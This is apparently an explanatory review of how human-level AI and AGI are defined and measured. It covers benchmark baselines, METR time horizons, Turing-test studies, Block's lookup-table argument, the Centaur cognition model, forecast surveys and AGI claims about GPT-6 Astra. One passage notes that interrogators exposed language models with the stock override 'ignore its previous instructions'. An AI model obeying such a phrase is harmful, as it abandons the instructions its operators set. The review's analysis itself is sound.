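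Benchmarks that do have a baseline can have other problems. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 63 has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so that score alone can't establish that a system beats a human average of 60.

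These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that never appeared at those conferences, including some of the best known.

A second review from 2025, by Kevin Wei and colleagues, examined human baselines. They used the literature on measurement to draw up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, then applied it to 115 baselines in evaluations of large AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about differences between people and machines, including the common claim that a model is "super-human".

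A narrow baseline can be good if the researchers describe it. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) compared models with 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, who had finished their psychiatry training but were not yet licensed. Six students answered each of the 1,737 questions, and the baseline was the average share who chose the right option. A model that beats this baseline knows more textbook psychiatry than those students, but it might still be worse than a practising psychiatrist, or worse than the students at talking to a patient. The study calls the baseline a "medical-student reference", and specialists judged the models' reasoning separately.

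*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the machine's, or to explain why there is no human baseline.

### Human times that are mostly estimates

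In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring a system by how long the tasks it can do would take a person. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a model attempts each task about eight times, and the researchers fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time a person would need. The *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

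A five-hour horizon means that the model has about a 50% chance of succeeding at tasks that take an expert five hours, not that it matches an expert for five hours. The horizon uses human time to measure how difficult a task is, so the result is only as good as that measure.

Most of the human completion times for long tasks are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 times are estimates. The older set had measured times for six of its 14 long tasks, so the share of long tasks with measured times fell just as models became able to do them.

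Errors in the estimates could also distort the trend. If the true horizon of the best models rises from one hour to eight hours in a year, it doubles three times, or once every four months. But if the estimates for long tasks are twice the real human times, the horizon will seem to reach 16 hours, which is four doublings, or one every three months. Estimates that were too low would make progress look slower than it is. Nobody knows which way the errors go, or whether they are large.

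METR measured how the choice of tasks affects its estimates. With the new set of tasks, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Most of the new estimates are within the old margins of error, but those margins are wide. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 320 minutes, also has a wide range, from 170 to 729.

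The standard for success also matters. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that systems do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. For example, a program can pass every automatic test but contain code that no colleague would accept.

### What a fully stated result can establish

Making the conditions explicit removes much of the disagreement over a score. A careful claim about Astra would be that it solved nearly all of 55 unfamiliar games about as efficiently as the typical member of the public who solved them, or more so, when its reasoning was preserved between moves and each game cost about $342. Someone who insists on the Standard harness can accept this and still deny that Astra is human-level at the games.

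The same result refutes the claim that no machine could do these tasks. The human baseline hardly matters for that purpose, as long as people can do the tasks.

Claims about tasks outside the test need more evidence. If evaluators draw 300 tasks at random from a larger collection and a system passes all of them, the evaluators can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than 1% of the tasks in the collection. But only 17% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling. ARC Prize designs its games by hand to be unlike one another and unlike existing games, so they aren't a random sample of anything people do. ARC Prize says that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals, and that it does not claim Astra is AGI.

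A claim about human abilities as a whole has the same gap as the Ingenia Theorem, because nobody has described the distribution of situations that people face.

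## Whether matching human outputs is enough

Even a good human baseline can't show whether a system is human-like, because researchers disagree about whether "human-like" means giving the same answers as people, making the same mistakes, or reasoning in the same way.

### Turing's test in 2025

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be the person, and then decides which is which. Turing predicted that machines would eventually play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

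In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Interrogators talked to a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. They analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it the rules and some recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table shows how often interrogators picked each system as the human.

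| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do no better than chance. GPT-4.5 and Llama passed among both undergraduates and Prolific workers with the persona prompt, but only among the Prolific workers with the basic prompt. Turing's figure of 70% is more lenient, since a machine meets it by winning 30% of its games. Both models met it overall even with the basic prompt, though not against the undergraduates. Sharing a campus and slang with the human witnesses may have helped the undergraduates.

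If GPT-4.5 had imitated people perfectly, interrogators would have judged it to be the human 50% of the time, rather than 73%. An interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The model's messages therefore differed from people's in ways that interrogators noticed but misinterpreted.

The result also depends on what interrogators ask. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a known trick for disrupting language models, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Not knowing something that any AI would know was also a good sign that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human-like a system seems rather than how intelligent it is.

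*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of the judges' 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and three undecided. With so few games, the true share of right verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 30 percentage points below the share of wrong ones to 36 points above it, so the test doesn't show that Finnish judges can't tell the model from a person.

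### A table of every conversation

Even a perfect score might not show that a machine thinks. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines programmers who list every possible one-hour conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

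The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them.

Block calculates the length of the list from an estimate that English has 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and arbitrarily supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) allows remarks of up to 500 characters, which gives the table more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

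Nobody could build such a table, and no machine could learn it from examples either. A learner that only stores conversations has no reply to a new one. Even if it had stored 10²⁰ of them, it would have only one in every 10¹⁴⁸⁰ possible conversations. To handle new conversations, it has to generalise, which requires an inductive bias.

A fairly short test can rule out a complete table. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) assumes that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits and that English carries about one bit per character. A table that filled the universe could then cover every conversation only up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say.

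The same calculation applies to Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A table of that size could cover every conversation only up to about 43 characters, or nine words, so Llama didn't win its games by looking up replies in a complete table. It may still have relied on memorised fragments, because small talk is much more predictable than the unrestricted questions Shieber has in mind.

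Shieber also argues that a limited number of conversations can be strong evidence of a general ability to converse. But his argument requires the conversations to be a random sample, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked whatever they liked.

### What the table shows about learnability

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses the table to answer Penrose's claim that no computer could match human thought. If conversations have a maximum length, a finite table can contain all the right replies, so a computer could in principle produce them. Anyone who thinks machines can't pass the test must therefore argue that passing it takes too many resources. One possibility is that any program that passes needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as the table's size does. Another, which the paper credits to the mathematician Gil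 Kalai, is that an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential resources.

Kalai's possibility is close to what van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved. Their formal problem also excludes Block's table, because it limits the program to *K* bits and no real developer could build a program large enough to contain the table. The table's existence therefore doesn't show that human-like behaviour is learnable, but a much shorter program might produce the same behaviour, so the table's size doesn't rule out learning it.

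Block accepts that the table may be physically impossible. He wants to refute the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone says, and a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. Shieber grants this, but argues that passing the test can still be excellent evidence of intelligence in any machine that could actually exist. These positions are compatible because good conversation can be strong evidence of intelligence without being the same thing.

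Other critics reject the thought experiment itself. McDermott argues that people need not have written the table's replies. An automatic procedure could have derived them from a program that models a human mind, much as programmers speed up software by calculating results in advance, and the table might then be as intelligent as the original program. This depends on whether looking up the result of earlier thinking counts as thinking, and Block denies that it does. *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

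Block's argument rules out one way of producing replies, but it doesn't imply that an intelligent machine has to think like a person. He also imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Psychology experiments allow a more controlled comparison than conversation, because researchers record each choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used such records to build Centaur. They further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments described in words, with over 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They trained it to predict only what participants did, not the instructions.

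Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of the training data and tested whether Centaur could predict their choices. Their measure is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64%), the original Llama 0.58 (56%), and existing cognitive models, each designed for a particular kind of task, 0.56 (57%). Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

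It also did well on experiments outside its training data:

- In a task that replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61.
- In a gambling task with three options, a number that no gambling task in Psych-101 had, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98.
- On logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. The typical probabilities are only 19% and 15%, so Centaur still left much of the behaviour unexplained.

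Centaur may be using a shortcut, however, because when it predicts a choice, it has access to the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. If someone repeats their last choice 90% of the time, a program that always predicts a repeat is right 90% of the time, even if it ignores the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) distinguishes this from a subtler shortcut, in which the model uses the layout of the text to locate the choices but ignores what the text means. Two earlier studies tested Centaur with some of the information removed or with misleading instructions, but each covered only four experiments, and neither could separate the effect of the text's content from that of its layout.

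In a harder test, the model plays through a whole experiment using its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tried this with a gambling task in which people averaged 52.8 points. Centaur averaged 54.1 and was about as willing as people to explore uncertain options. In another task, its simulated players varied in strategy much as real people do.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur was much better at predicting choices than at generating them. In a task where the better option changes partway through, Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did, but when it did the task itself, in some runs it never adapted to the change. A model can therefore predict a person's next choice well and still fail to behave like that person when it makes every choice itself.

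### Whether Centaur models cognition

Some critics argue that even perfect predictions would not make Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it provides no mechanism for how people think. The paper adds that the same method could model almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not it came from people. This is consistent with van Rooij and Guest's point that tide tables predicted tides without explaining them.

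*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't. It argues that Centaur's makers assume functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. But even functionalism doesn't justify an inference from outputs alone, because it also concerns how a system's internal states affect one another. Block's table produces the right outputs without the internal states of a mind.

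Binz and colleagues also offer some evidence beyond choices. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty about each response accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for one based on the cognitive models. Centaur's internal states also predicted human brain activity better after the extra training. These results make it more plausible that Centaur and people use similar processes, but they don't establish it, because two systems that track the same facts about a task can have correlated internal states even if they use those facts differently.

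Centaur can be useful to psychologists without being a theory of the mind. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that researchers have used it to revise a simple, interpretable model of one task until that model predicted people's behaviour almost as well as Centaur did. The explanation comes from the simple model, and Centaur's accuracy is a measure of how much of people's behaviour there is to explain.

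### The same mistakes

Comparing the mistakes of a person and a machine can show differences that comparing their accuracy would miss. Suppose each labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on about 81 photographs and both wrong on about one, so their results match on about 82. If they mislabel the same ten photographs, their results match on all 100. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, but they have difficulty with the same photographs only in the second.

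*Beyond accuracy* (2020) proposes a measure of this called *error consistency*, which compares how often two decision-makers agree with how often they would agree by chance. It can be calculated as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the example, this score is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The paper argues that when two decision-makers are both usually right, their few mistakes are the most informative cases. A machine doesn't need a score of 1 to be human-like, because people don't all make the same mistakes. A fair standard is the score people get when compared with one another.

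*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* compared the mistakes of Centaur and people on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data. Players sort cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or shape, and learn only whether each choice was right. The rule later changes without warning. Continuing to use the old rule is a *perseveration error*, and abandoning a rule that still works is a *set-loss error*. Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people and was less accurate overall. A model designed for the task also predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. This is only one task, but it shows that Centaur's success at prediction doesn't guarantee human-like errors in a new setting.

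### What follows from a match or a mismatch

Turing tests and predictions of held-out choices are evidence about whether a machine answers as people do, at least for the people and tasks in the study. To learn whether it makes human mistakes, researchers have to compare its errors with people's case by case, or let it act on its own and see what mistakes it makes. Similar errors also suggest a similar process, because different methods are less likely to make the same errors. But a machine trained on human mistakes may copy them without sharing their cause. Maia-2's beginner mistakes at chess, for example, don't show that it overlooks threats for the same reasons beginners do.

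Response times are better evidence about process, as with the two machines that multiply by different methods. But a machine can imitate timing too. McDermott points out that Block's table would have to store typing delays, so that it took longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Jones and Bergen's models also delayed their replies according to the length of the messages. Researchers who want to know how a machine works therefore have to examine and alter its internal states as well as observe its behaviour.

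A mismatch in answers doesn't prove a difference in process either. Interrogators picked the real person in only 27% of the games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, even though the people they rejected were thinking like humans. People with the same mental abilities also give different answers when they know different things. As Stockfish showed, none of these comparisons determines whether a machine is human-level.

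The Ingenia Theorem is about a program's answers, because AI-by-Learning doesn't require the program to work as the mind does. So even if Centaur lacks cognition, as critics say, that doesn't support the theorem. Centaur's predictions don't refute it either, because they cover a limited set of experiments, and van Rooij and Guest already allow for success on well-defined tasks. If a learned system answered as humans do across the full range of human situations, even with inner workings nothing like ours, van Rooij and colleagues would be wrong that nobody can build such a system in practice.

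## How the definition changes forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived

Forecasts of AGI, and claims that it has arrived, are mostly about human-level performance, regardless of how the machine achieves it. They differ on which people the machine has to match, on how much of their work, and at what cost. A small change in wording can move a forecast by decades.

### Every task or every occupation

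In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One was about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about *full automation of labour*, which exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, the researchers told participants to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

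The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Each participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the participants' middle answers, although they are often called medians.

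The two dates are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The chance of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence, and anyone who held both forecasts would be inconsistent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, suggests that full automation is harder because it also requires economic deployment, but the wording of the question excludes deployment.

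Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, though they mention some possibilities. The 774 people who answered the question about occupations first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job likely to be among the last automated. The 1,714 who answered the question about tasks did none of this. Someone who has just thought about surgeons may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

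The form of the question also changes forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. Some participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist by fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Statistical choices also affect the result. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a 2024 reanalysis, pools the answers about tasks and occupations, fits more flexible curves and takes the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean. It gets 2073. The older method gives an 80% chance of automating every occupation only by 2843. A mean can produce such late dates because a minority can keep it from reaching high probabilities. If a quarter of participants thought that automation would take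 a thousand years, the mean probability could not reach 80% before then, even if everyone else expected automation next year.

The next survey in the series took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the survey's 50% dates are 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation. The gap shrank from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, though the two dates should be the same. The 1,580 people in the analysis answered before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew participants.

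### Dates from 2028 to 2050

The forecasting website Metaculus uses more concrete tests in its questions about two systems. In July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for the first "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first "general AI system."

To count as weakly general, a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a competition for chatbots;
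- get at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, having trained on fewer than ten such exams;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The question about the first general system requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score high on exam questions in many subjects and on programming problems, and be able to build a complicated model car from instructions. Building the car requires robotics, which the weaker question doesn't require.

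Some of these conditions have little to do with ability. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the third condition even if it is very good at mathematics. The 2028 date is partly a forecast of when someone will build and test a system that fits the rules. The Turing tests also require a machine to seem human, and a human-level system might not.

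The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments), set a much higher bar. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires an AGI to be commercially available and to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that met this standard in only 499 occupations out of 500 would not be an AGI. GPT-6 Astra cost ten times as much as people on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and it would also fail the definition if its relative cost at work were similar.

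A footnote on the same page instead describes the target as a commercial system that outperforms the best people on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Under this description, the system has to beat more capable people but doesn't have to do as much of the work.

| Target | Who answered | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | 2028 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus forecasters, July 2026 | 2032 |
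| Machines can do every task | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

The last column mixes conditional and unconditional dates. The institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did, and the median answer was 2050. For a forecaster who held both views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% × 50%, or 40%. The conditional chance by 2065 was 75%, which makes 60% overall, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The institute's date is therefore several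 years earlier than it would be in an ordinary forecast, and its gap from the Metaculus dates is larger than it appears in the table.

The panels also differ, since anyone can join Metaculus while the institute recruits its experts. When the institute asked experts and superforecasters about the same definition, their medians were only three years apart, which gives some idea of how much the choice of panel matters. The same experts gave a median of 2030 for a narrower target, an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Their median for AGI was twenty years later, which suggests that much of the delay comes from the definition. But nobody has asked the institute's panel about the Metaculus criteria, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 18-year gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definition and how much from the choice of forecasters.

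Agreeing on a definition wouldn't remove all disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They also find that forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions. The direction of change is therefore better established than any of the predicted dates.

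### The claim that AGI came before Astra

Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argued that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. In their view, general intelligence doesn't require a human way of thinking or superhuman ability. It also doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, which would be unfair to demand from a machine because no person has either. They think we should judge machines' intelligence as we judge other people's, by what they say and do. Their evidence includes GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test.

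This is a good argument against definitions that no person could meet, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's. It is weaker against definitions that list abilities almost everyone has. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term memories, and a critic can say that a machine without this ability isn't at the human level, however well it does on other abilities.

But a memory gap like that doesn't always count against a person. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet his IQ remained above average. Few people would say he had no general intelligence. He couldn't live independently, though, and would have failed any definition based on doing most jobs. So the memory gap is a strong objection if "human-level" means being able to take over a person's work, but a much weaker one if it means being able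 to reason about many subjects.

In a small October 2026 survey by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% of 103 AI researchers said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Another 24.3% expected AGI within two years, and 3.9% thought it could never be built.

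Those answers are far more optimistic than the dates in the table. The definition is one likely reason, because "a wide range" of tasks is much less than every task or every occupation. The survey is also later than the others, and the 22.3% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the sample was random. Puzzlingly, only 19.4% said current methods are sufficient for AGI, so a few of those who believe it exists apparently weren't sure current methods could produce it.

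### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026), citing Axios, reports that Brockman said he personally believed AGI had been reached but would leave users to decide. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

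Three days later, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. His post also promoted his company's chips, mentioning that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units. Brockman shared the claim. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we're now moving into the AGI era", whether one considers the first AGI to be this model, the last one or the next one. Evidence about Astra probably could not refute a claim that applies equally to its predecessor and its successor.

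The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the ten criteria that he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, drew up for a 2024 bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Many people can meet some of the criteria, such as following the plot of a new film, but others require writing a Pulitzer-worthy book or making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. Hardly anyone could meet all ten, so failing to do so doesn't show that Astra is below the level of a typical person. Marcus also says that Astra falls short "by conventional definitions", but the definitions in use differ too much for any to be the conventional one.

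The definition in OpenAI's charter, which concerns autonomous systems and economically valuable work, provides a clearer test. In OpenAI results reported by Business Standard, Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. The previous model scored 65.7% on the computer test and took 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 for Astra. This is clear progress towards autonomy, but the scores cover only sets of test tasks, and the charter requires a comparison with people across most of the economy. Nobody has published such a comparison for Astra, so the claim that it meets OpenAI's definition is unproven.

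Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the subject of much of the public debate, can't settle whether Astra is an AGI, because the answer depends on the definition. Chen and his co-authors would presumably accept every published result about Astra and call it an AGI, while someone using the Forecasting Research Institute's definition could accept the same results and disagree.

### OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

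For several years, the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI. OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had been achieved, using the definition in its charter. This gave OpenAI an interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft an interest in disputing the declaration.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profit to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than intelligence, but the test covered profit that systems could make, so the companies could still disagree about what a system would earn in future. The threshold was also based on what investors were owed rather than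 on human ability. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, AGI would have required half the profit, with no change in the technology.

The companies replaced these arrangements in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so, and Microsoft would retain its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. The panel took the decision away from a party with money at stake, but the public summary of the terms gave no criteria for the experts to apply.

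Under the terms OpenAI and Microsoft announced in April 2026, the revenue payments no longer depend on AGI. They continue until 2030 whatever progress OpenAI makes, up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. These dates and the cap are much easier to enforce than a definition of general intelligence. Under these terms, Brockman's remarks in September did not affect when the payments end.

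### Should researchers drop the term?

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think AI researchers should also stop organising their work around AGI. In *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), they describe six traps that discussion of AGI makes worse. One is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word believe they share a goal when they don't. Another is *generality debt*, in which developers who say they are building something "general" can put off deciding what it should do, for whom and how well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend pursuing multiple specific goals and giving other disciplines and communities a larger role in choosing them.

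The dispute about Astra illustrates the first trap. Huang and Marcus appeared to disagree about a model, but Huang gave no standard, so it isn't clear what they disagreed about. The objection holds even if AGI is possible, because a goal can be achievable under each of five definitions and still be a poor goal if nobody says which one they mean.

Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. Computers can estimate someone's age from an image of their retina, for instance, which he argues no unaided person could learn to do. He concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence.

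He also quotes a thought experiment by Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a device scrambled them in a baby, always in the same way. The signals would contain the same information, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image, so human vision depends on an inductive bias that suits ordinary eyes. A learner without that bias would do equally well with either arrangement, though it would probably need far more examples to learn from the ordinary one than a learner with the bias would.

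These examples show that people are specialised, but not that anything else is general in Yampolskiy's sense, because any inductive bias makes some patterns easier to learn and others harder. Yampolskiy replies that an AI could escape the no-free-lunch theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing among them. But a program that chooses among algorithms is an algorithm too, so the theorems still apply. If no possible agent meets a definition, we learn little about people from their failure to meet it. His distinction between human-level AI and AGI is still useful, because it exposes the assumption that matching people would amount to unlimited generality.

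*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, proposes replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. Such a system can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no skill. The emphasis on learning helps because a system doesn't have to be good at everything already. But researchers still have to decide, as they do with AGI, which tasks are important, which people the system must exceed and how long it may take to learn.

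Another reason to keep the old term is that an imperfect target can be informative if its wording stays the same. Governments draw poverty lines at somewhat arbitrary incomes, but the statistics still show whether poverty is rising or falling. AI Impacts has likewise asked about high-level machine intelligence in four surveys, and the 50% date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. We can learn something about researchers' expectations from that change, even though the target is crude and the question about occupations gives such different dates.

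The poverty line works because anyone can look up where it is set. A bare announcement that AGI has arrived has no such defined threshold, so the analogy supports keeping defined targets, but it doesn't support claims like Huang's.

Planners don't need to agree on what AGI means either. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on their probability. They recommend observable triggers for revising plans, such as AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. The first trigger is fairly specific but lacks a success rate. The second would need a rule for what counts as substantial automation before anyone could apply it. If AI writes most of the code for a project but people choose the question and check the results, one evaluator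 could count the whole project as substantially automated and another could count none of it.
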